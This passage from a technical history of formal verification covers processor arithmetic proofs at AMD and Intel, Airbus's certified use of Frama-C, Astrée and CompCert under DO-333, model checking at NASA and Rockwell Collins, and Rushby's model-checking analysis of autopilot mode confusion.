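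In 1995 Clarke, Steven German and Xudong Zhao proved a similar division algorithm correct, using a program that combined theorem proving with symbolic algebra. Harald Ruess, Natarajan Shankar and Mandayam Srivas later did the same in PVS. Clarke, Wing and colleagues say that the first method runs automatically and could have detected the Pentium error, but it could have done so only if someone had applied it to the table that the script produced. As Clarke and Kurshan point out, a proof about the intended table would have succeeded and the chip would still have been wrong.

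### Division at AMD, and an avionics processor

Intel's competitor AMD was then preparing a processor called the AMD5K86. In 1995 Moore and Matt Kaufmann, of Computational Logic, worked with AMD's Tom Lynch to verify the processor's division routine. The routine was microcode, a small program inside the processor that carries out one complicated instruction as a series of simpler ones. Lynch had written an informal proof that the routine was correct, and the three of them turned it into a formal proof in ACL2. They found gaps and mistakes in the informal proof, but the microcode was correct. The work took about nine weeks, after which AMD's testers could spend their time on other routines.

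The following year, David Russinoff used ACL2 to check the same processor's square root routine. This time the microcode itself contained bugs, and he proved the final version correct after they had been fixed. The two cases together are better evidence for the method than either alone. Checking both routines was worthwhile, even though one proof attempt found only mistakes in an informal argument, because nobody could have known in advance which routine contained the bugs.

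Arithmetic routines are unusually well suited to proof because their specifications are short. A division routine has to return the exact quotient, rounded to a number the processor can store. A whole instruction set needs a far longer description. Between 1993 and 1995, Srivas of SRI International and Steven Miller of the avionics company Rockwell used PVS to specify part of the AAMP5, a microprocessor for aircraft equipment. They specified 108 of its 209 instructions and verified the microcode for 11 (about 5 per cent of the instruction set), which they chose as representative. This is good evidence that the method can handle a commercial processor's microcode, but it leaves most of the AAMP5 unverified.

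Between 1992 and 1996, Bishop Brock of Computational Logic described an entire Motorola signal processor in ACL2, including its more than 250 registers and a pipeline in which three instructions overlap. He updated the description as the design changed. He also wrote a simpler version without the pipeline and proved that the two agree on a certain class of programs. He used the description to verify several signal-processing programs in executable form.

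### Running a circuit on symbols

Intel's engineers needed a method that could verify large arithmetic circuits without years of interactive proof. They chose symbolic trajectory evaluation, which Carl-Johan Seger and Randal Bryant had developed. It resembles ordinary simulation, except that the inputs can be symbols instead of particular bits.

Take a selector, a circuit that passes on one of two inputs. If the control signal s is 1 the output is a, and if s is 0 the output is b:

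```
out = (s ∧ a) ∨ (¬s ∧ b)
```

To prove that the output is a when s is 1, an ordinary simulator needs four runs, one for each combination of a and b. A symbolic simulator needs only one, because it sets s to 1 and leaves a and b as symbols. The first part of the formula becomes a and the second becomes 0, so the output is a.

The value of b made no difference, so there was no need to store a symbol for it either. Symbolic trajectory evaluation has a special value, X, for a signal that could be 0 or 1. The expression 0 ∧ X is 0 whatever X stands for, while 1 ∧ X is X. In the example, ¬s is 0, so the engineer can set b to X and ¬s ∧ b is still 0. With a and b 64 bits wide, one run with 64 symbols and 64 Xs covers all 2^128 combinations.

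Using X loses information. Suppose a and b are both 1 and s is X. The real circuit outputs 1 whether s is 0 or 1, but the simulator evaluates each half of the formula as X ∧ 1, which is X, and so outputs X. It does not track that the two halves depend on the same signal. If the engineer uses a symbol for s instead, the output is s ∨ ¬s, which is 1. An X in the result therefore means the run is inconclusive. It never leads to a false proof, because X, like the abstractions that model checkers use, allows at least everything the real circuit can do.

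A trajectory is the sequence of signal values over several clock cycles. The engineer states which values enter the circuit at which cycle and which should come out later, and the program checks that those inputs always produce those outputs. A fourth value marks a contradiction, for example when the engineer has set a signal to 0 and the circuit forces it to 1.

Engineers spend most of their effort deciding where to use symbols. Intel's system stores the symbolic value of each signal as a decision diagram. If a diagram grows beyond a chosen size, the program can replace it with X, and the result is still valid if the final answer is definite. Engineers also split problems into cases. Suppose that in one case exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. The program can replace x with a new symbol t and y with ¬t, so that the simulation covers only this case. Floating-point addition needs case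 splitting. Multiplication is too hard even with it, so the engineers divide the multiplier into stages and verify them one after another.

### Replacing tests on the Core i7

Intel first applied the method to floating-point circuits on the Pentium Pro, as a single research project. The method became part of product development on the Pentium 4. On the Core 2, it covered almost every calculating circuit in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out microinstructions, which are the simple steps that make up each instruction. The Core i7's execution cluster had more than 2,700 different microinstructions, and Intel made proof the main way of checking the cluster.

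For every microinstruction, and every port through which it could enter the cluster, the team proved a statement of this form:

```
assumptions → result = specification(operands)
```

The team automatically turned the assumptions about the rest of the processor into checks that ran alongside simulations of the whole chip, and many of the assumptions proved wrong or too restrictive. To justify the assumptions about the cluster's own control circuits, the engineers had to find an inductive invariant, and the one they found had about 800 parts. It was so long mainly because the chip saves power by stopping the clock in unused circuits, so the engineers couldn't assume that a signal had been updated.

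The work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people on the project at a time. Kaivola and colleagues considered this effort comparable to that of a normal testing team for such a cluster, though slightly high. The team reran the proofs on part of the changing design every night and on all of it every week, using a fraction of the computing time simulation would have needed.

Intel dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster, in which engineers list the interesting situations and run random inputs until they have hit most of them. It did not drop simulation altogether. Engineers still simulated early versions of the cluster, and simulations of the whole chip continued. The proofs missed five faults:

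| Fault | Why the proof missed it | Where it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong signal when the chip stored negative infinity by a certain route | The specification left this case open | Manufactured chips |
| Two threads changed a setting at once, and both received the same value | The team had not yet verified this circuit | Manufactured chips |
| The wrong kind of memory error at an address boundary | The cluster obeyed a protocol that was itself wrong | Manufactured chips |
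| A wrongly raised precision flag | The specification and the circuit both came from an older design | Whole-chip simulation |
| Reading a constant spoiled the flags of a later comparison | The team had not yet verified this circuit | Whole-chip simulation |

Three bugs reached manufactured chips, the fewest for any cluster of the processor. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five misses to incorrect specifications and two to unfinished work, and conclude that none came from a failure of the methodology. That conclusion is generous, since writing the specifications was a large part of the method. But no circuit on the list failed after being proved correct against a correct specification, as soundness should guarantee.

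Intel's experience also suggests why companies find it hard to adopt proof gradually. If a team adds proof after thorough testing, the tests have already found most of the bugs, so proof finds only a few more, and only after a lot of work. If the team proves some features and tests the rest, it still has to run most of the tests, because engineers rely on tests of familiar features to expose problems they didn't think of. Proof saves work only when it replaces the testing of a whole component. Intel could do this because it had verified similar clusters before and could reuse its code and methods. A company starting from nothing would have had to solve research problems while the design team waited.

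The proofs covered single microinstructions, but a complicated instruction such as cosine runs a whole microprogram. *Microcode Verification* (2014) describes a way to connect the two levels in ACL2. Its model of a processor's microinstructions runs about 250,000 of them a second, fast enough to serve as a simulator. The model also supports proofs about whole microcode routines, and further proofs link parts of it to the hardware.

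### Who checks what

Equivalence checking may be the most widely used formal technique in chip design, and it needs no specification of what the chip is meant to do. Engineers first write a design in a hardware description language, and later stages turn it into gates and transistors. An equivalence checker proves that two of these versions compute the same thing. By the mid-1990s IBM was using its checker, Verity, on entire processors with millions of transistors. Verity treated each version as a set of logical functions and used decision diagrams to compare them. Engineers don't have to write temporal logic for this, but the check won't catch an error in the original design if the transistors reproduce it.

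At Intel, the work on a processor divided roughly as follows in the Core i7 project:

| Question | Main method |
|---|---|
| Does an early version of the design basically work? | Simulation |
| Does each microinstruction give the right result? | Symbolic simulation and invariants |
| Is there a bug in this particular corner of the design? | Bounded model checking |
| Do the clusters work together as the manual requires? | Simulation of the whole chip |
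| Do the circuit schematics match the design? | Equivalence checking |
| Does the silicon behave as the logic predicts? | Tests on manufactured chips |

Engineers still need to test the manufactured chip because electrical effects can make a circuit behave differently from its logical description. Tests on silicon also run far faster than simulation, though engineers can see much less of what happens inside the chip.

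Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) write in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* that comprehensive formal verification of execution clusters had been standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades. The Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities had shown that programs could extract secret data from a processor even when all its calculations were correct. Bar Kama and Kaivola adapted the existing symbolic simulations to look for such leaks. According to their conference slides, they found potential leaks in the execution cluster that Intel had not known about.

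These accounts come from Intel's own engineers and cover the part of a processor best suited to proof, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Siemens EDA, which sells both simulators and formal tools, commissions the best-known surveys of chip verification from the Wilson Research Group, so the surveys' figures for the adoption of formal tools are less convincing than independent figures would be.

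Engineers have also begun to use language models to draft assertions, the short formal requirements that a checker tests against a design. Suppose a manual says that the bus grants every request within three cycles. A language model might write this in SystemVerilog Assertions as:

```
req |-> ##[1:3] gnt
```

This assertion requires a grant one, two or three cycles after every request. A formal tool can quickly decide whether the design satisfies it, but not whether it is the right assertion. The assertion rejects a grant in the same cycle as the request, which the manual may have been meant to allow. It also lets one grant answer three requests, if they arrive in three consecutive cycles and the grant comes in the fourth.

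A language model that writes assertions from the circuit's code instead of the manual can make a worse mistake, because it may turn a bug into a requirement that the faulty design then passes. Much the same thing happened without AI to the precision flag on the Core i7, when the specification and the circuit inherited the same outdated material. One safeguard is to break the design on purpose, for instance by removing the grant signal, and check whether the assertion fails. Counting the generated assertions that the design passes is a poor substitute, since vacuous ones pass too.

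## Verifying flight software and getting the proof accepted

Intel could replace tests with proofs on its own authority, but an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that its software is fit to fly. The usual way is to follow DO-178, guidance that the American organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish jointly. The 1992 version, DO-178B, relied on testing. Its successor, DO-178C, came out in December 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333.

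### What a certifier asks for

DO-178 sets objectives without prescribing how to write the software, and the manufacturer supplies evidence for each objective. The demands depend on the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues report in *Formalise to automate* that Airbus's fly-by-wire, warning and communication software is typically at levels A to C, and its maintenance software at D or E.

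Engineers turn the requirements for the aircraft system into high-level software requirements, such as "the program is never in error state E1". They refine these into low-level requirements, which describe what each function computes. They then write the source code and compile it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and all code to a requirement. Reviewers check the result of each step against the previous one, and testers run the executable code against both levels of requirement, with normal and abnormal inputs.

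The certifier also wants to know whether there were enough tests, so engineers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's structure the tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, wrote that verification can cost up to seven times as much as other development activities. They also credited DO-178B with a remarkable record, since nobody had attributed a fatality to software that implemented its requirements incorrectly. That record does not cover software that correctly implemented a bad requirement, and they noted that errors in systems already in service tend to come from bad requirements.

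An engineer who relies on a program's result instead of a manual check must show that the program is dependable. A companion document, DO-330, covers this process, which is called tool qualification. Qualification applies to a tool used with particular options on a particular kind of machine, so there can be many combinations to qualify. Airbus wrote software that detects a new combination and runs the qualification tests automatically. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* points out that few formal tools had gone through the process. Between 2014 and 2016, the agency paid for two studies of whether they could.

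### What DO-333 changed

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. Airbus was already using proof in place of some tests, but had to get the authorities to agree to it as an exception. The group that drafted the supplement included people from Airbus, Rockwell Collins and NASA. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described its proposals in 2010. A manufacturer could use a formal analysis as evidence on three conditions:

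- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method is sound, and the manufacturer can justify this.
- The manufacturer has described and justified every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.

The second condition rules out some useful techniques, such as bounded model checking when nobody has shown that the bound is large enough. Someone must also review each formal requirement against the English sentence it came from.

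Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, which doesn't run the code. DO-333 replaces it with four activities:

| Activity | What the engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Cover | They have verified each requirement completely and justified the assumptions |
| Complete | The requirements give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output |
| Data flow | Outputs depend only on the inputs that the design intends |
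| Extraneous code | No code lacks a requirement |

DO-333 leaves the last of these to review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that no tool can find all such code without raising too many false alarms to be useful. A tool that raised fewer would miss some cases and so be unsound, which DO-178C does not allow. For the second activity, engineers can check that their requirements cover every input, but no formal method can detect every requirement they forgot to write.

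### A unit proof at Airbus

Unit testing checks one function at a time, and unit proof does the same job with a theorem. Brahmi and colleagues give a real example from a driver for direct memory access, a mechanism that copies data without occupying the processor. The function reads a 32-bit status register and reports whether a transfer has finished. One bit of the register means "busy" and another means "error". With its names shortened, the contract is:

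```
in every case            read the register exactly once
busy                     return BUSY
not busy, error          return ERROR
not busy, no error       return OK
```

The three return cases cover every combination of the two bits without overlapping, so the contract is complete in DO-333's sense. The C code, also shortened, is:

```
code = OK;
v = channel->SR;
if (v & 4)        code = BUSY;
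else if (v & 16)  code = ERROR;
return code;
```

The expression v & 4 picks out the busy bit, which is worth 4, and v & 16 picks out the error bit.

An Airbus program translates the contract into the notation of Frama-C, a verification tool for C. Frama-C works backwards from the required result, as Hoare did, and produces proof obligations, formulas that must be true if the code is to meet the contract. For the busy case, the obligation amounts to this:

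```
(v & 4) ≠ 0  →
     ( (v & 4) ≠ 0                  →  BUSY = BUSY  )
  ∧  ( (v & 4) = 0 ∧ (v & 16) ≠ 0   →  ERROR = BUSY )
  ∧  ( (v & 4) = 0 ∧ (v & 16) = 0   →  OK = BUSY    )
```

Each line in brackets stands for one path through the code. The first is obviously true. The other two end in false equations, but they apply only when the busy bit is 0, which the assumption at the top rules out. The obligation therefore holds for all 4,294,967,296 values of the register. The SMT solver Alt-Ergo proves it automatically.

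Under the older process, an engineer read an informal pseudo-code description of the function, chose inputs and expected outputs by hand, and ran the tests on the type of processor used in the aircraft. Colleagues then reviewed the tests. Natural choices for v are 4, 16 and 0. Suppose the programmer had checked the error bit before the busy bit. All three tests would still pass, and together they would exercise every line and every branch. But when both bits are set, v is 20 and the function returns ERROR instead of BUSY. A careful tester would have tried 20 as well, but the proof would fail even if nobody had thought of that case.

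A function must read the register only once because the hardware can change it at any moment. If the function read it twice, it might combine a busy bit from one read with an error bit from the other. Frama-C checks this rule by treating each access as an event and comparing the list of events with the contract.

Unit proof has replaced some tests of critical software on the A380, the A400M military transport and the A350. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra work of checking the compiler's output, largely because engineers can rerun the proofs when the software changes. Someone still has to supply the invariants for functions with loops.

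### Abstract interpretation and Astrée

To make its proofs easier, Frama-C assumes that pointers such as "channel" are valid and that no calculation overflows. An error elsewhere in the program could make either assumption false, so engineers have to check the whole program for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array or producing a number too large to store. A number too large to store caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

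Airbus uses an analyser called Astrée to verify flight software. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began writing it in November 2001. It relies on abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the late 1970s. Astrée analyses all possible runs of a program at once by replacing exact values with simpler descriptions, such as intervals. For example, if x is between 0 and 10, then x + 5 is between 5 and 15.

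A loop could take the analyser as many rounds as the program itself. Consider a counter:

```
i = 0;
while (i < 1000)  i = i + 1;
```

At the top of the loop, the interval for i is first [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2]. After a few rounds, because the upper end keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with the largest number the variable can hold, a step called widening. The resulting interval is correct but much too wide. In another pass, the analyser uses the loop's condition, which limits i to at most 999 inside the loop. Adding 1 gives at most 1000, so the interval shrinks to [0, 1000].

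Like the abstractions in model checking, the intervals allow everything the real program can do and sometimes more, and the extra values cause false alarms. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives this example:

```
B = (X == 0);
if (!B)  Y = 1 / X;
```

The division is safe because it happens only when B is false, which means X is not 0. An analyser that stores only a separate interval for each variable misses this connection and warns of a division by zero. Astrée also records relations between variables, so it raises no alarm.

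Flight control programs contain harder cases, such as digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining new readings with earlier outputs. One filter on the same page adds 1.5 times the last output and subtracts 0.7 times the one before. If an analyser tracks only that both outputs lie between −b and b, these two terms could add up to 2.2b, so its interval more than doubles at each step. The filter's actual output stays bounded because the two terms partly cancel. Astrée uses a special description of filters to find that this output stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05.

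Such a tool is usable only if it raises few false alarms. If a program has 100,000 operations that could go wrong, alarms on one per cent of them leave engineers a thousand cases to investigate. They can't ignore an alarm, because the error it warns of could hide another. After warning that an array index may be too large, Astrée continues its analysis as if it were not, since nobody can predict what the program would do otherwise.

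In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe how Airbus dealt with the alarms on one control program in 2007. The program had about 200,000 lines of C and more than 10,000 global variables, and each analysis took about six hours on a PC.

| Analysis | Alarms | What the engineers did next |
|---|---|---|
| First | 467 | Used a new option that makes Astrée widen half as often |
| Second | 327 | Told Astrée to treat each position in certain tables separately |
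| Third | 11 | Investigated the remaining alarms |
| Final | 0 | |

The change after the second analysis concerned a function that looks up two neighbouring entries in a table and divides by their difference. In a table with the entries 0, 10 and 30, the lower entry is 0 or 10 and the upper one is 10 or 30. Using intervals, Astrée computes a difference between 0 and 30 and warns of a possible division by zero. If it analyses each position separately, the difference is 10 or 20, and the alarm disappears.

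Delmas and Souyris write that one of the last eleven alarms was obviously not a false alarm. The program checked that two inputs were large enough, then divided by their sum. But both inputs were volatile, so the hardware could change them between the check and the division. The contract for the status function avoids this danger by allowing only one reading.

In November 2003 Astrée also analysed the A340's primary flight control software, 132,000 lines, in an hour and twenty minutes with no false alarms. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that the A380's fly-by-wire code took 14 hours, again with none. Reaching zero alarms required a tool built for one family of programs, though, and sometimes its developers had to change it. The first alarms in Airbus's study fell only after the researchers had added the new widening option. AstréeA, a version for programs whose tasks run concurrently,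 could analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus code after four years of work, but with many alarms, according to *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency ANR.

Dassault Aviation combined the two techniques on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. Its engineers wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred internal conditions, mostly limits on the ranges of variables. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 per cent of them and Frama-C's deductive prover the rest. Setting this up took about a person-month, as much as the manual analysis it replaced, so it saved time only on later releases, roughly a person-month each.

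### Model checking on the ground and a deadlock in space

Airbus considered model checking irrelevant to its purpose, which was to verify the finished code. Model checkers have been more useful earlier in development, when engineers can still change the design easily.

In 1997 Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix at NASA's Ames Research Center used SPIN on part of Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence system that was to control the Deep Space 1 probe. They translated the code that coordinates its parallel tasks from Lisp into SPIN's modelling language, simplified it to keep the number of states manageable, and found five concurrency errors that nobody had noticed. One kind of error arises when a task does this:

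```
if (nothing has happened)
    wait for a signal
```

If the event occurs after the check but before the task starts waiting, the task misses the signal but still waits for it. The remedy is to combine the check and the start of the wait into a single step that no other task can interrupt.

In May 1999 Remote Agent took control of the probe, 96 million kilometres from Earth, and deadlocked. The cause was a gap of this type in code that the three had not modelled. Engineers had tested that code, but the tasks had never interleaved in the order that triggers the deadlock. SPIN's result was correct for the code it covered, but nobody had followed it up by searching the rest of the program for the same mistake.

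Rockwell Collins, which makes avionics, tried to avoid writing models by hand. Its engineers already designed software as diagrams in commercial tools such as Simulink, and other programs generated code from those diagrams. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes software that the company developed with the University of Minnesota to translate the diagrams into models for several model checkers and theorem provers. On the ADGS-2100, a cockpit display system, the engineers used NuSMV, a successor of McMillan's SMV, to check the logic that decides which information appears on which screen. They checked more than 500 properties and found 98 errors in early versions of the design.

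In a trial on the flight control system of an unmanned aircraft, two teams worked from the same requirements for the logic that handles redundant sensors. The team using a model checker found twelve errors, and the team writing tests found none. A full certification campaign would have included far more tests, so the trial doesn't show that testing would have missed all twelve, but it does show that model checking found them sooner.

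### NASA Langley's guidance for manufacturers

NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia spent decades getting companies to try these methods. It supported the work on the AAMP5 processor, and its researchers contributed to a two-volume NASA guidebook in the 1990s. The guidebook's main example, specified in PVS, was SAFER, a small jet pack that brings an astronaut back to the spacecraft. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, John Rushby of SRI wrote a thorough guide for the FAA in 1993 that concentrated on deductive proof. DO-333 also covers model checking and abstract interpretation, which had since become practical.

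DO-333 permits formal methods but does not tell applicants what evidence to give the certifier, so in 2012 NASA Langley commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. The resulting 198-page report, *Formal methods case studies for DO-333* (Cofer and Miller, 2014), applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system in three separate studies. Each study shows evidence that could satisfy particular objectives of DO-178C. The studies are worked examples, and nobody had to defend their evidence before a certification authority. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* states that the material does not amount to a complete certification effort.

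### A helicopter under attack

DO-178 deals with accidents, but military customers also need software that can withstand attacks. In 2012 the American defence research agency DARPA began funding High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to build vehicle software that attackers could not take over. Its teams generated code from small special-purpose languages in which many common mistakes are impossible, and ran it on seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

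In 2015 DARPA had a team of professional hackers attack the helicopter's computers, starting with control of the part of the system that handled a camera. They had six weeks to get from there into the parts that fly the aircraft, and they failed. This result is expected from the proof that seL4 lets programs in separate compartments interfere with each other only through permitted channels.

The attack was still a test, so it couldn't rule out that another team would have succeeded. It was valuable because the attackers could target the proof's assumptions as well as the code. A kernel proof assumes that the hardware works as documented and that someone has configured the compartments correctly, and hackers have good reason to attack those assumptions first.

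### What still needs testing

The aircraft runs machine code, and most of these proofs are about C. DO-333 therefore requires evidence that whatever engineers proved about the source code remains true after compilation. The traditional answer was to keep the compiler's optimisations modest, so that people could match the machine code to the source. Airbus has been moving to CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved in Coq that the machine code behaves as the source does. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain how Airbus's tools support one another:

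| Tool | What it establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Frama-C | Each function meets its contract | Valid pointers and no overflow |
| Astrée | The program has no run-time errors | The stated ranges of the inputs |
| CompCert | The machine code behaves like the source | No undefined behaviour in the source |

Astrée establishes what the other two assume, and CompCert ensures that all the results also hold for the machine code. The remaining assumption, about the inputs, concerns sensors and other equipment, so engineers have to justify it from outside the software. CompCert can also make programs faster, because engineers no longer have to avoid optimisation. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, cite a 12 per cent reduction in the worst-case running time of some Airbus software.

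Timing needs a separate analysis because C does not specify how long a statement takes. Airbus applies abstract interpretation to the machine code to calculate upper limits on running time and stack memory. These limits are based on a description of the processor, and checking that description still requires tests on the real equipment.

Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main way of verifying executable code. Airbus's practice confirms this. The company writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it checks the software against them with integration tests, which also cover timing and interaction with hardware. It still unit-tests functions written in assembly language and C functions that are too irregular to prove easily. Because the contracts are formal, a tool can generate most of each test from them, and the engineer only has to choose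 the inputs.

In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues reported that Airbus was using this mixed process on two medium-sized projects. About 90 per cent of the code was suitable for unit proof, and about 90 per cent of the proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied the loop invariants. Airbus had hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. The team had not reached that target but was confident of a 50 per cent cut, though it had no definite measurements yet. Airbus planned to use the process on larger projects, including a new flight warning computer for the A320 family.

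The 2011 guidance is still the basis for approving airborne software in 2026. It assumes that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, which nobody knows how to do for a neural network. For conventional software, the methods that have lasted are mostly those that ordinary developers can run. In a conference presentation, Airbus (2004) already said that its standard avionics developers must be able to use the tools and that the investment must pay off early.

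## Checking cockpit automation against what the pilot believes

Flight software can meet its specification and still surprise the crew. An autopilot has several modes, each a different way of controlling the aircraft, and the same button or wheel may do different things in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes an automated system is in a different mode from the one it is actually in. The operator may then give the wrong command, or give the right one and expect the wrong response. Psychologists call the operator's idea of how the automation behaves a mental model.

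### Crashes, reports and simulators

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The autopilot could fly a descent at a chosen angle or vertical speed, and the crew set both with the same knob. The cause was never certain, but a leading explanation is that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where the same setting meant 3,300 feet a minute. At 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is only about 800 feet a minute.

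Butler, Miller and colleagues wrote in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion* that in January 1995 the magazine Aviation Week listed 184 incidents and accidents involving mode awareness, including the Strasbourg crash. In *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, Miller and Potts (1999) trace the number to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that the magazine described. The researchers had found the 184 incidents in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American crews send reports voluntarily, so Strasbourg was probably not among them. Because reporting is voluntary, the number can't show how often mode confusion happens, but 74 per cent of the errors concerned vertical navigation, which suggests where to look.

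*Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots. In the survey, 73 per cent said they had selected a wrong mode by mistake, and about 61 per cent agreed that parts of the automation still surprised them.

NASA researchers had 22 airline crews fly realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators and saw five cases in which an aircraft left its assigned altitude. Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center described one of these cases in enough detail for others to model it.

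### A climb to 5,000 feet

The crew had broken off a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the altitude capture. When the capture is armed, the autopilot levels off at the selected altitude; otherwise the aircraft keeps climbing. The captain then selected a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute.

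Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed a button that made the autopilot hold a constant airspeed instead of a constant rate of climb. The capture was still armed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to start levelling off. It switched automatically to a levelling mode, labelled ALT CAP, and disarmed the capture. ALT disappeared from the window that shows what is armed. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to set a climb rate of about 4,000 feet a minute. The autopilot left the levelling mode and switched to that climb rate. Because the capture was disarmed, it no longer had an altitude at which to stop climbing.

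As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle, which controls engine power. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeated "altitude". His explanation was wrong too, because the capture had armed but the autopilot had then disarmed it. He could hardly have noticed in time, because no one can read a display and stop a moving hand within a tenth of a second.

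### A pilot with one variable

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) represented the pilot's mental model as a second machine running alongside the autopilot. He used Murφ, the model checker that Dill's group had applied to cache protocols, to search for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

In the mental model, the pilot believes that the pitch mode, which controls the aircraft vertically, determines how it climbs, and that the capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The pilot also believes that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, unless the pilot disarms it. Such a pilot may have heard of the levelling mode but regards it as a detail of how the capture works.

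Rushby left out altitudes, speeds and rates of climb. The autopilot has two variables, its pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. The pilot has one, whether he or she believes a capture is in force. Six events can change them:

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Mode becomes vertical speed | No change |
| Pilot selects airspeed | Mode becomes airspeed | No change |
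| Pilot selects hold | Mode becomes hold | No change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture arms, or disarms if armed | Switches in the same way |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | If armed, mode becomes levelling and capture disarms | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the altitude | If levelling or armed, mode becomes hold and capture disarms | Becomes "no capture" |

An invariant links the pilot to the machine:

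```
believed = (armed or mode is levelling)
```

The right-hand side has two parts because the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude in either case. Murφ explored the reachable states and found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz Pentium II:

| Event | Mode | Armed | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | no | no |
| Pilot presses the capture button | vertical speed | yes | yes |
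| Aircraft comes near the altitude | levelling | no | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | yes |

In the third row the invariant still holds, because the autopilot is levelling off. In the last row the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, but it won't. The same thing happened in the simulator, where the flaps and the airspeed button were also involved.

The rules also allow impossible flights, such as reaching an altitude without first coming near it. As with a coarse abstraction, this may cause false alarms but cannot make the checker miss a violation of the invariant.

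Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) use diagrams to show the same result in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*. The mental model has three states: altitude hold, capture active and capture not active. The autopilot has four, because an active capture may be armed or levelling off. They merge those two states into one, so that both diagrams have the same states, and then compare the arrows. In the mental model, selecting vertical speed during a capture leaves the capture active. The merged autopilot diagram has that arrow too, but it also has a second arrow with the same label that leads to "capture not active". A designer can find this mismatch by hand when the diagram has four states, but not when it has thousands.

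Rushby could have tried to write the pilot's expectation in temporal logic instead. Leveson and Palmer had described the expectation as a link between arming the capture and eventually reaching and holding the altitude, which sounds like a liveness formula. Rushby objected that the formula would need an exception for a pilot who disarms the capture on purpose, and that this is not easy to state. That objection seems weak, because LTL can express it:

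```
G (armed → F (holding the altitude ∨ pilot disarms))
```

His other, stronger objection is that the formula includes an altitude, so the model would have to describe how an aircraft climbs and would become much more complicated. If the pilot's belief is a variable instead, the checker only has to compare one mode setting with another.

### Repairing the autopilot

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the fault by examining a formal specification by hand. They suggested keeping the capture armed while the aircraft levelled off and disarming it only when the autopilot entered altitude hold. With that change, the capture would have stayed armed when the captain turned the wheel.

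Rushby changed his rules accordingly and ran Murφ again. It found another surprise after only two events. The pilot arms the capture and then selects hold, which now disarms the capture, but the pilot still believes it is armed. If a crew cleared to 5,000 feet selected hold to pause at 3,000 and then resumed the climb, the aircraft would fly straight through 5,000 feet. The repair had introduced this problem, which was also present in Leveson and Palmer's specification, although they had not reported it. They had warned that the repair might conflict with other goals and that the autopilot might begin to switch rapidly between modes.

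Rushby did not know what a real aircraft does in this situation, and several remedies seemed reasonable to him. He chose to let hold suspend the capture without disarming it. Murφ then found a third surprise. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft starts levelling off near the altitude, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. The capture disarms, but the autopilot is already in its levelling mode, so the aircraft levels off anyway. The original design had a similar fault, because the second press would have armed the capture again when the pilot meant to cancel it. Leveson and Palmer's specification had a button that the pilot pushes in or pulls out, so the same sequence did not arise.

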